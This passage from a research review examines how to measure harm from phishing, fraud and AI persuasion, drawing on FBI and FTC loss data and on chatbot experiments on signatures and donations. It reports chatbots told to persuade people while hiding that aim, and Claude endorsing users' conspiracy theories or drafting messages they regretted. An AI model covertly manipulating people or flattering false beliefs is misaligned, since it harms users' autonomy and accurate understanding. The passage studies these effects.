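Survey answers may still identify which emails are more dangerous. In *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020) had people rate how suspicious phishing and ordinary emails seemed, then compared the ratings with how well the same phishing emails had worked outside the laboratory. Emails that had fooled more people received lower suspicion ratings. This gives some support to the comparison between levels in *Engineered Persuasion*, which also compares emails.

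Hakim and colleagues could not tell whether less suspicious people are more likely to fall for phishing, because the people who rated the emails were not the ones who had received them in the field. Their results therefore don show that an employer could use such a test to find its most vulnerable staff. *Phishing in the Wild* offers some evidence on whether suspicion and susceptibility are linked. Researchers sent each of 153 employees of a national laboratory one of four phishing emails during working hours, without warning, and surveyed them afterwards. How suspicious employees said they had been of the email predicted whether they were susceptible to it. But because they were surveyed afterwards, those who hadn't fallen for the email might have remembered being more suspicious than they really were.

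### Suspicion in a conversation with an AI

The AI persuasion experiments discussed so far mainly measure whether the AI changed what people thought or did. Researchers could also measure how people defend themselves, and most of these defenses have a rough counterpart in phishing.

| Response to a phishing email | Counterpart in a conversation | Other reasons it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming suspicious | Noticing that the chatbot is trying to persuade | General distrust of AI |
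| Deleting the email | Ending the conversation | Boredom or lack of time |
| Investigating | Checking a claim elsewhere | Interest in the subject |
| Reporting | Flagging the conversation to the company that runs the chatbot | Disagreement with what it said |

Noticing the intent is the easiest outcome to measure, because researchers can ask participants about it afterwards. But it protects people less than recognising a phishing email does. Once people know that a login page is fake, they have little reason to type in a password, but they can know that a chatbot is promoting something and still accept its advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, more than half the participants chose a sponsored product even though they had been warned and the products were clearly labelled. An experiment would therefore need to record both whether people noticed the attempt and whether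 it worked.

Ending a conversation is a real action, but researchers often treat people who leave as missing data. The compliance rates in the romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues, for example, left out the ten people who withdrew. They probably hadn't detected anything, but losing interest in a real scam protects a person just as well as suspicion does. Researchers could ask people why they left and report results for everyone who started as well as for those who finished.

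Checking a claim may be the most informative response, because it can lead people to accept true claims as well as reject false ones. An experiment could give participants a search engine during the conversation and record whether they used it. It would also need to record which claims they looked up, since people who check only the claims they dislike may end up with a less accurate picture than people who check none.

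All these measures need honest conversations for comparison, just as a phishing test needs legitimate emails. Suppose half the participants talk to a chatbot that uses manipulative tactics and half to one that presents a fair case, and everyone then says whether the chatbot tried to manipulate them. Without a prior warning, 40% of the first group and 10% of the second say yes, which gives a *d′* of 1.03. With a warning, the figures are 70% and 40%. Many more people now identify the manipulation, but *d′* falls to 0.78 because the warning also makes people distrust the fair chatbot. If the subject were vaccination or debt advice, that distrust could itself do harm.

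Flagging a conversation could protect other people, but less directly than reporting an email. A security team can search for copies of a reported message, whereas a chatbot may use different words with every user. The company that runs the chatbot could still look for the same tactic in other conversations, block a customer who had set it up to deceive people, or change the model for everyone. The time from the first flag to that change would be the closest equivalent to the time taken to remove a phishing email.

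## Losses and other realised harm

A stolen password causes its owner no loss until someone uses it, and a person who believes a scammer hasn't lost any money until it leaves their account. Defences at these last steps stop many attacks that an experiment would already have counted as successes.

### From a password or a promise to a loss

A criminal with a stolen password first has to log in, which a second login step may prevent. The account then has to contain something worth taking. In business email compromise, a fraud against people who regularly make large transfers, criminals take over or imitate a mailbox and ask for a payment to a new account. Someone has to approve the payment, and a phone call to the supplier they are impersonating would expose the fraud. The bank may also hold the transfer. If it goes through, the criminals still have to move the money before anyone freezes it.

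A scam victim who has come to trust the criminal makes the payment personally, so password managers and login checks offer no protection. The remaining safeguards are the bank, the victim's family and the victim's own doubts.

Some of these late defences appear in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025 the centre tried to have stolen funds frozen in 3,900 cases, in which criminals had attempted to take $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of this, or 58%. Most fraud never reaches the centre in time for a freeze, and the frozen money equals only about 3% of the losses that people reported that year.

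A late defence can undo an apparent success, as two linked cases show. In March 2025 an older person buying a property in Missouri received an email with false instructions for a payment of more than $1.3 million. The FBI had the receiving account frozen. In April a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the payment, and the sending bank recalled it. The attack on the city was a complete success if measured by whether the deception worked, but the city may have permanently lost little or no money.

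### Counting only what would not have happened anyway

Realised harm is loss or injury that occurred and would not have occurred without the manipulation:

$$\text{realised harm} = \text{loss with the manipulation} - \text{loss without it}$$

Influence counts as realised harm only if it leaves someone worse off. A person who signs a petition after talking to a chatbot has changed their behaviour but may have lost nothing. When someone sends £5,000 to a fake charity, their loss is £5,000 minus whatever the bank recovers and whatever they would have lost to a similar scam anyway.

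Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened to an individual victim, so every figure for harm prevented or caused relies on an assumption about it. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI contacts people it believes are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam. It notified 3,780 of them in 2025 and estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. The true saving depends on how much more they would have sent without the warning, and some would have run out of money or become suspicious on their own.

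### What the FBI's totals count

IC3 received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The pattern varies a great deal by type of crime:

| Crime type | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint | Complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,127 | 0.4% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,374 | 2.0% |
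| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8,649 million | $118,500 | 6.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | $2,135 million | $44,664 | 1.2% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047 million | $123,005 | 0.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,126 | 2.7% |
| **All complaints** | 1,008,597 | $20,877 million | $20,699 | 2.2% |

In the FBI's data, phishing accounts for more complaints than any other crime but about 1% of the losses. That share probably understates the harm, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. When a phishing email leads to a diverted company payment, the loss probably appears under business email compromise. The complaints that remain under phishing likely include many from people who noticed the message and lost nothing.

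Reported losses omit some costs. The FBI records losses of only $32 million from 3,611 complaints about ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. That figure normally excludes lost business, staff time, damaged equipment and the cost of outside help, and some victims don't report an amount.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, but those from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. A seventeenfold rise in one age group while the total fell by a third looks more like a change in how people filed complaints, or how the FBI sorted them, than a change in what criminals did.

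### A few very large losses

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, runs a separate database of fraud reports. It includes some complaints filed with the FBI, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

In *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025*, the FTC (2025) describes 109,580 reports from people aged 60 and over who lost money in 2024. The median loss was $900, but the mean was about $22,000 because 5,125 people lost more than $100,000 each. Their reports were 5% of the total but accounted for 68% of the money lost. Without them, the mean would fall to about $7,400.

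The growth in losses comes from the same small group. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of older people reporting a loss rose by 59%, while the total they lost rose by 300%. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) reports that losses became slightly more concentrated in 2025, when 6% of older people's loss reports accounted for 70% of the money.

The median loss describes the typical victim, but a bank deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean. An AI system that helped criminals find and hold on to a few more wealthy victims could sharply raise total losses without changing the median.

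The skew also makes the amount of money lost a poor outcome measure for an experiment. Suppose a bank tests a new warning on two groups, each expected to contain 1,000 victims without the warning, with losses like those in the FTC's data. Each group should include about 47 losses above $100,000, averaging around $320,000. Chance variation in the number of these large losses could make the two groups' totals differ by up to about 27% in either direction even if the warning does nothing, so the experiment could easily miss a real reduction of 20%.

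### People who never report

Most victims don't report their losses to any authority, so researchers estimate total losses by dividing the reported losses by the share of losses they think victims report. Lowering that share from 10% to 5% raises the estimate from ten times the reported losses to twenty times.

The FTC draws on two studies of reporting. In surveys, 4.8% of fraud victims said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Most of them had lost small amounts. The other study used the customer records of companies the FTC had prosecuted to check how many victims had complained. The rate was 2.0% in cases with average losses under $1,000 and 6.7% in cases with higher average losses. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

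This is a serious gap, because losses of at least $10,000 made up 93% of the money reported in 2024. The FTC therefore gives two estimates. Both assume that victims report 2.0% of losses under $1,000 and 6.7% of those between $1,000 and $10,000. For larger losses, one assumes that victims report 6.7% and the other that they report everything. Applying the same method to rates in between gives:

| Share of losses of $10,000 or more that victims report | Estimated US fraud losses in 2024 |
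|---|---|
| 100% (the FTC's low estimate) | $31 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion |
| 25% | $67 billion |
| 14% | $104 billion |
| 6.7% (the FTC's high estimate) | $196 billion |

The reported total was $12.8 billion. The other figures in the table depend on assumptions, and the sixfold range comes from a single rate that nobody has measured. The low estimate is almost certainly too low, since some people surely hide even large losses. The high estimate applies a rate from ordinary consumer fraud to people who have lost their savings and so have much more reason to seek help.

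The range of estimated fraud losses among older people has since widened. They reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, and the FTC estimated the true figure at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*).

Multiplying reported losses by a single number gives a total that is just as uncertain, even though it looks more precise. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI by 7.1, because a 2017 government survey found that about 14% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. It calls this conservative and notes that some studies find reporting rates of 4–5%, which would imply multipliers of 20 to 25 and a total between $418 billion and $522 billion. But using the same multiplier for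 every loss assumes that someone who lost $500,000 is no more likely to report it than someone who lost $50. If people report large losses more often, even 7.1 could be too high.

Reporting rates can also change over time. The FTC cites a study by two economists who found that redesigning its reporting website to make it easier to use substantially increased the number of reports. On a chart of complaints, this increase would look like a rise in fraud.

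American agencies have not agreed on a common definition of scams. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, has recommended that they adopt one and produce a single estimate of the number of victims. The FBI and FTC have raised concerns, including that their legal mandates differ.

### Breach investigations

Victims who file complaints often know very little about how an attack began, whereas breach investigators start from the technical evidence. Verizon's annual report, the best-known account of such investigations and the source of the simulation click rates discussed earlier, classifies breaches by how the attackers got in. According to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, attackers entered by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 13%. People contributed in some way to 62% of breaches.

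The 13% doesn't measure password phishing. Criminals can also guess or buy passwords, and SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity*, a commentary on the 2024 edition, reports that Verizon's team often could not prove how attackers had obtained the credentials. The 62%, by contrast, is too broad to measure manipulation.

These percentages are also shares of all breaches, so they can fall while the number of victims rises. If phishing causes 200 of 1,000 breaches one year and 240 of 1,500 the next, its share drops from 20% to 16% even though it causes 40 more breaches. And because investigators study attacks that succeeded, their data can't show how many attempts failed.

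Counting breaches gives a small intrusion the same weight as a ruinous one. IBM's annual study also reports what breaches cost. ASIS's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that the 2026 edition covered 602 organisations, and that attacks using voice or text-message phishing cost an average of $5.29 million. The breaches involved between 2,590 and 115,380 records, so the study leaves out the smallest and the largest. This keeps a few enormous cases from dominating the average, but multiplying $5.29 million by the number of breaches in a country would therefore not give the national cost.

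### Whether AI was used, and whether it mattered

The FBI's latest report lists 22,364 complaints of crime involving AI, with $893 million in losses, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

The label means only that the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It would apply to a complaint about a fake investment in an AI company even if a human wrote every message, but not to one about an AI-written phishing email unless the victim suspected AI and mentioned it. This may be why AI appears in 6% of investment complaints, where criminals can use it as a selling point or show a faked celebrity video, but in only 0.4% of phishing complaints. The crime types listed in the breakdown add up to 13,496 complaints, which leaves about 40% of the total unexplained.

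The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall and concludes that many victims do not realise that AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the comparison can't show it, because the same gap would appear if victims always recognised AI and criminals rarely used it.

Novak points out that the FTC's latest report on older people has no data on AI scams. The Consumer Federation of America multiplies the FBI's figure for AI-related losses by 7.1 to get $6.3 billion. The multiplier adjusts for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without knowing that the scam used AI. The federation also describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to its $148 billion total, although the FBI's overall figure already includes the AI complaints.

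Even a perfect record of AI use would not show how much harm AI caused. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write its messages and takes £1 million from 100 people. Without the chatbot, it would have hired more writers and taken £800,000 from 80 people. The manipulation caused £1 million of harm, of which AI added £200,000. Adding up the losses from complaints labelled as involving AI would attribute the whole £1 million to AI. If the chatbot had only saved the gang wages, it would have added nothing to the victims' losses, at least until the gang spent the savings on reaching more people.

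The harm that AI has added could therefore be more or less than the $893 million. Better evidence would have to come from the criminals' side, such as seized computers that show how many people a gang contacted, and how much it took from them, before and after it adopted AI.

### Harm without a bill

Ranking crimes by financial loss can put some of the worst at the bottom. In sextortion, criminals threaten to publish sexual images of the victim. The FBI received 11,316 sextortion reports from people under 20 in 2025, with losses of about $115 each. People aged 60 and over made about half as many reports but lost around $2,400 each. Financial loss is a poor measure of the harm to teenagers, which is mostly fear and shame. The FBI warns that these feelings often keep victims from asking for help.

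Financial scams can also put victims at risk of suicide. The FBI contacted 3,780 people through Operation Level Up, choosing them only because they were sending money to a scammer, and referred 38 of them (about 1%) to a specialist for suicide intervention.

Other harms fall on people who never dealt with the criminal. The FBI describes applicants who use faked voices in online job interviews, often to gain access to an employer's network. The FBI sees little direct financial loss from this because the applicants are generally not trying to steal money.

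### Evidence from real conversations

A person who comes away from a chatbot with a false belief, or who acts on advice they later regret, has no loss to report and no obvious place to report what happened. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to look for such cases. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two academic groups examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using a tool that summarises patterns without showing researchers the raw text.

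The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because the researchers could see only single conversations, they mainly measured the potential for these outcomes. The most common severe form, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as a risk factor rather than a harm.

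| | What the study could use | What remained an inference or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirming a user's persecution story | Whether the user believed it more firmly afterwards |
| Values | Claude declaring a user's partner "toxic" | Whether the user would have reached the same view alone |
| Actions | Claude writing a complete message to send | Whether the user sent it, unless they said so |

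The study comes closest to showing realised harm in some conversations where the users' own messages provided evidence of it. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed and had acted on them. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". These cases can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs, because most people who regret a message have no reason to return to the same conversation and tell the chatbot.

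The study also had no comparison group. Without Claude, someone who already believed that their neighbours were spying on them might still have acted on that belief, and someone who asked for a script for a difficult message might have sent a worse one. The study does not show that Claude was trying to influence anyone. Many of these users had asked it to decide for them, so the findings concern harm from excessive agreement and dependence at least as much as harm from manipulation.

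Complaints would be an especially poor way to detect this kind of harm. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Such conversations also made up a larger share of those with user feedback in late 2025 than in late 2024. The researchers don't know why the share rose, but suggest that a change in who chose to give feedback could explain it.

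### Grading influence operations by how far they spread

Covert political campaigns raise a similar problem, because their intended victims may never learn that they were targets. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of online influence operations, proposed a way to compare them in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), an essay for the Brookings Institution. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
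|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its claims |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or to a call for violence |

The scale suits investigators because they can usually see where a story has spread long before they can tell whether it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI used it in a May 2024 report on five covert operations that had used its models, and placed none of them above Category 2. Its later threat reports have used the same scale. These ratings are evidence that an operation with AI-written posts does not necessarily reach a large audience.

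The first five categories measure reach, though, which is a form of exposure. A newspaper can repeat a false story that none of its readers believe. Only Category 6 requires a consequence, and even then the government might have taken the same action anyway. A low grade is also weaker evidence about campaigns that work through private conversations, since a chatbot could persuade many people one at a time without anything spreading in public. The grade describes the whole operation, so it doesn't show whether AI helped it spread.

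### How low losses can hide high risk

Data on harm arrive late. In the study by Oest and colleagues, fraud occurred an average of five days after a victim visited a phishing page, but an investment scam can run for months. When Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 victims, 78% did not know they were being scammed. Until then, these roughly 2,900 people were losing money and had no reason to file a complaint. If a new AI model made such scams more effective, complaints would start to rise only after many victims had realised they were being scammed.

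Good defences can delay the point at which a growing threat shows up in losses. Suppose criminals make a million attempts in one year, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs £2,000. The next year they use AI to make three million attempts, but banks improve their checks and only one in 3,000 succeeds. Losses are £2 million in both years. If the criminals then got round the new checks and the old success rate returned, losses would rise to £6 million.

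Records of failed attempts would reveal the change earlier. The FTC has some of these records. About 74% of older people's fraud reports in 2024 mentioned no loss. But older people may file more of these reports because they are better at avoiding fraud or because they are more willing to report it, and the FTC can't tell which.

Criminals may already be able to get around one of the main defences, freezing transfers, by using cryptocurrency. Freezing works best while the money is still in a bank account, and cryptocurrency is usually harder to recover. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency made up $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

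## Changed opinions and changed actions in AI persuasion experiments

Most experiments on AI persuasion record what people say they believe. A smaller number count actions, such as signing a petition or giving to charity, and almost none measure losses. The way of arguing that most changes stated beliefs can differ from the one that most changes actions.

### From two ratings to an effect

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a chatbot, and then rate their agreement again. Answers also shift when people think about a subject for longer or answer less carefully the second time, so the average change between the two ratings does not measure the chatbot's effect alone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of British political issues, therefore compares the final opinions of people who talked to a chatbot with those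 of a control group.

The first rating still helps, because it predicts much of the variation in the second. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance, and the experiment needs only about a third as many people. Asking twice might distort the answers, since people may stick to their first answer to look consistent. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes a 2021 test by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, who found that the extra question made estimates more precise without biasing them.

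An effect of 13 percentage points can describe a slight increase in support for a policy or a large change in what people did. When opinions are measured on a scale from 0 to 100, it means that they moved by 13 points on average. Everyone might have gone from 60 to 73, in which case nobody changed sides. For petition signing, it means that 13 more people in every hundred signed.

Other researchers report the shift in standard deviations, dividing it by a measure of how widely opinions vary. A 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points, and 0.5 if it is 10. A chatbot will therefore seem more persuasive on a subject where people already hold similar views, even if it moves them by the same number of points.

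### Guessing what the researcher wants

Someone who has spent several minutes hearing why they should support a petition can guess which answer the researchers expect. If they give that answer to be helpful, the researchers will count them as persuaded. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Comparing them with a control group doesn't remove the problem, because people whose conversation was about recycling don't get the same hint.

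Demand effects, in which participants respond as they think the researchers want, seem to be small in most survey experiments. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them what the researchers hoped to find did not alter the results. Even offering participants money to answer as the researchers expected had no consistent effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants believed about the researchers' aims in 11 classic tasks and estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

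In the second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbots raised support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations. A demand effect at the bound of 0.13 could account for most of that increase, so the bound is not small compared with this effect.

*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, discusses the possibility that people ignored the hints because they were barely reading, which would make the results less reassuring. Chatbot experiments usually exclude participants who fail a check on their attention or engagement, so the people who remain may be better than the average survey respondent at guessing a study's purpose.

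In their comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. This is a fair defence of the 1.9 points that remained at the follow-up, but a much weaker one for the other 11 of the original 12.9 points. Those 11 points might have been a real change that faded, or a wish to please that had gone by the second survey.

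De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from their review that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. For a chatbot experiment, that could mean presenting the follow-up as an unrelated survey so that participants don't connect it with the conversation.

Counting actions helps too, because pleasing the researcher then takes effort or money, though a participant may still sign a petition or give away a few pence to be agreeable. People's own reports of what they did are much weaker evidence. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, compared participants' answers with turnout records and found that 28% had reported voting when they had not. The treatment had nearly the same effects among these people as among accurate reporters, so the false answers did not seem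 to bias the comparison between groups, but they would badly distort an estimate of turnout.

### The ends of the scale, and the months afterwards

A person who already gives the highest rating can't raise it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinions and 3.7 points for someone three quarters of the way up. They acknowledge that part of this gap may exist because people who already agreed had less room to change. An experiment on a popular cause will therefore tend to show smaller opinion effects than one on a divisive cause, even with the same chatbot.

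A rating taken straight after the conversation probably measures the effect at its peak. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. Five to ten months after the comparison with human persuaders, 14% of the AI's effect remained, while the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

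If the shift in opinion had kept shrinking by 60% every month, only 1% of it would have been left after five months. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change disappears quickly and a small part lasts. If so, a one-month follow-up would be a poor guide to the effect at the end of the year.

### Chatbots that collected signatures

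Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in their petition experiments. They told the AI models to persuade people to sign without revealing this aim. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

The first study, in September 2025, compared five AI models and several styles of instruction. The second, in March 2026, compared eight persuasion strategies. Both counted real signatures, and both also gave participants chances to help the organisation behind the petition:

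| Action | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the organisation, not an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points (about 8p) | not measured |
| Clicks in a tedious task that raised money, out of 100 | +2.3 | not measured |

The clicking result is the weakest, because it was no longer statistically significant without a single petition about child poverty. The effect on signatures is much better supported, because it appeared in two separate samples and was fairly consistent across petitions.

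Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first study had 15 conditions, one for each combination of five models and three styles of persuasion, and the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, and the researchers conclude that findings about attitudes "may generalize poorly to behaviour".

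Much of the existing research ranks models by how much they change opinions, which may not predict how much they change actions. For example, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The order might be quite different for a campaign that wanted signatures or donations.

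### How much can 15 points show?

A correlation from 15 conditions is very imprecise, however many people took part. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation *r* among *n* points is to convert it to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal, add and subtract the margin, and convert back:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{margin} = \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

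| | Conditions | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | True correlation needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Second study | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Both combined | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 | 0.59 |

The combined row is only a rough guide, since one study varied models and prompts and the other varied strategies. The data are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. In that case, the strategy that changes opinions more would also collect more signatures in about two out of three comparisons, which is often enough to help someone choose between chatbots. But the data are equally compatible with a modest negative correlation, in which case ranking strategies by opinion change would predict their ranking by signatures worse than chance.

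Random error in each data point makes any real link harder to see. The first study had roughly 430 people in each condition, so each signing rate has a margin of error of up to about 5 percentage points. Among fifteen equally effective conditions, the highest and lowest signing rates could easily differ by 7 or 8 percentage points by chance.

The second study had about 1,000 people per strategy, and the published test of whether the strategies differed can be used to estimate the error. Chance alone would give a test statistic of about 7, but the actual value was 22.4, so a little under a third of the variation in signing effects was noise. Noise of that size would reduce a perfect correlation only to about 0.83, so it can't by itself explain the observed correlation of 0.18. The study's main weakness is that it compared only eight strategies.

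The effects on signing were also close together, ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so the least effective strategy achieved about two thirds as much as the best. The effects on support varied more than tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Because the strategies produced similar numbers of signatures, there was little variation for changes in opinion to predict. Adding much weaker persuaders, such as a short leaflet or a chatbot told to make a feeble case, might reveal a link that isn't visible among eight strong strategies, since the persuasive conversations raised both support and signing compared with a neutral chat.

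The correlations therefore don't show whether changes in opinion and changes in action are linked. They do rule out a nearly perfect link, at least in the first study, unless noise there was severe. So researchers can't assume that the chatbot that changes the most minds will also get the most people to act.

### Facts change opinions more reliably than they collect signatures

Comparing the chatbots' prompts gives better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first study, a prompt to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, while a mixture of randomly chosen prompts raised it by 0.07. Their effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points respectively.

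In the second study, the information strategy was again among the best at changing opinions, but came last for signatures:

| Strategy | The chatbot's instructions | Increase in signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | Choose freely among all the other strategies | 23.7 points |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 points |
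| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the cause | 16.2 points |

The effects of the remaining four strategies fell between those in the last two rows. On average, the seven alternatives to issue information raised signing by about 20 points, 4 points more than information did. With groups this large, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly 1 to 7 points. Information seems to be worse at getting signatures, though by how much is uncertain, and its 16-point effect is still large.

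Participants also rated how much they had learned. In the first study, conditions where people reported learning more also changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.96) but did not produce more signatures (−0.15, with an interval of −0.61 to 0.39). Because these intervals do not overlap, this comparison is stronger evidence for a difference in mechanism than the correlation of 0.05. However, the same people reported both their learning and their opinions. Someone who feels convinced may say that they learned a lot, which would strengthen the first correlation but not affect the second.

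Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that facts help change beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory its user believed. A version that supplied relevant facts without an explicit aim to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. Halving the length of the replies didn't detectably weaken the effect. Only the version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument was clearly less effective.

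### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Political scientists distinguish between persuasion, which changes what people want, and mobilisation, which gets people to act on what they already want. Hackenburg and colleagues see this distinction in their results, where opinions changed mainly among the unconvinced and signing rose mainly among supporters.

A robustness check suggested that the limits of the agreement scale did not cause this pattern, although they could have been a simpler explanation for the smaller change in supporters' opinions. The researchers defined supporters as people who rated their agreement above 5 out of 7, so their ratings could rise by less than two points. The scale's limits also can't explain why unconvinced people were less responsive on signing, because a person either signs or doesn't. The comparison between supporters and others was exploratory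 and should be tested in new data.

Mobilisation can change people's actions without changing their opinions. In an invented example of this, half of the participants already support a petition, and two chatbots use different approaches.

| | Facts about the issue | A concrete plan to act |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion change, unconvinced | 12 points | 4 points |
| Opinion change, supporters | 2 points | 2 points |
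| **Opinion change, everyone** | **7 points** | **3 points** |
| Increase in signing, unconvinced | 8 points | 8 points |
| Increase in signing, supporters | 24 points | 34 points |
| **Increase in signing, everyone** | **16 points** | **21 points** |

The factual chatbot changes opinions more than twice as much as the planning chatbot, but the planning chatbot gets more signatures because it prompts supporters to act, while facts they already accept do not. Its lead in signatures also depends on how many participants support the petition, and would shrink from 5 points to 1 if only one in ten did.

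An experiment that measured only opinions would miss most of the planning chatbot's effect. This matters for political risk because turning out people who already agree can win an election without changing anyone's mind. But an extra signature from a supporter is weaker evidence of manipulation than one from someone who opposed the cause beforehand, because a supporter who signs after a reminder may be doing what they would have chosen to do with more time.

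### AI against debaters and canvassers

The comparison with expert humans by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in June 2026 and later extended, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of its four experiments measured opinions on British policy issues:

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
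| Top tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters coached using the AI that beat them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The human debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average.

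AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Across the human and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved.

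Those results depend on the factor that did least to increase signatures in the petition experiments, so AI's lead might have disappeared when people had to act. The fourth experiment tested this with donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, or discussed a neutral subject with a chatbot. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

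Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective. This ratio is less certain than the gap, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. If AI's lead is held at the measured 14.7p, that range would make AI anywhere from about twice to more than ten times as effective.

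AI also persuaded a larger share of people to donate than the canvassers did, by 6.0 percentage points (interval 2.6 to 9.5). Even if the additional donors had each given the whole pound, they would account for only 6p of the 14.7p difference, so most of it came from larger gifts. The average gift among donors was 12.9p higher in the AI group, but AI may have persuaded different kinds of people to donate. Comparisons among people who click on phishing links have the same problem.

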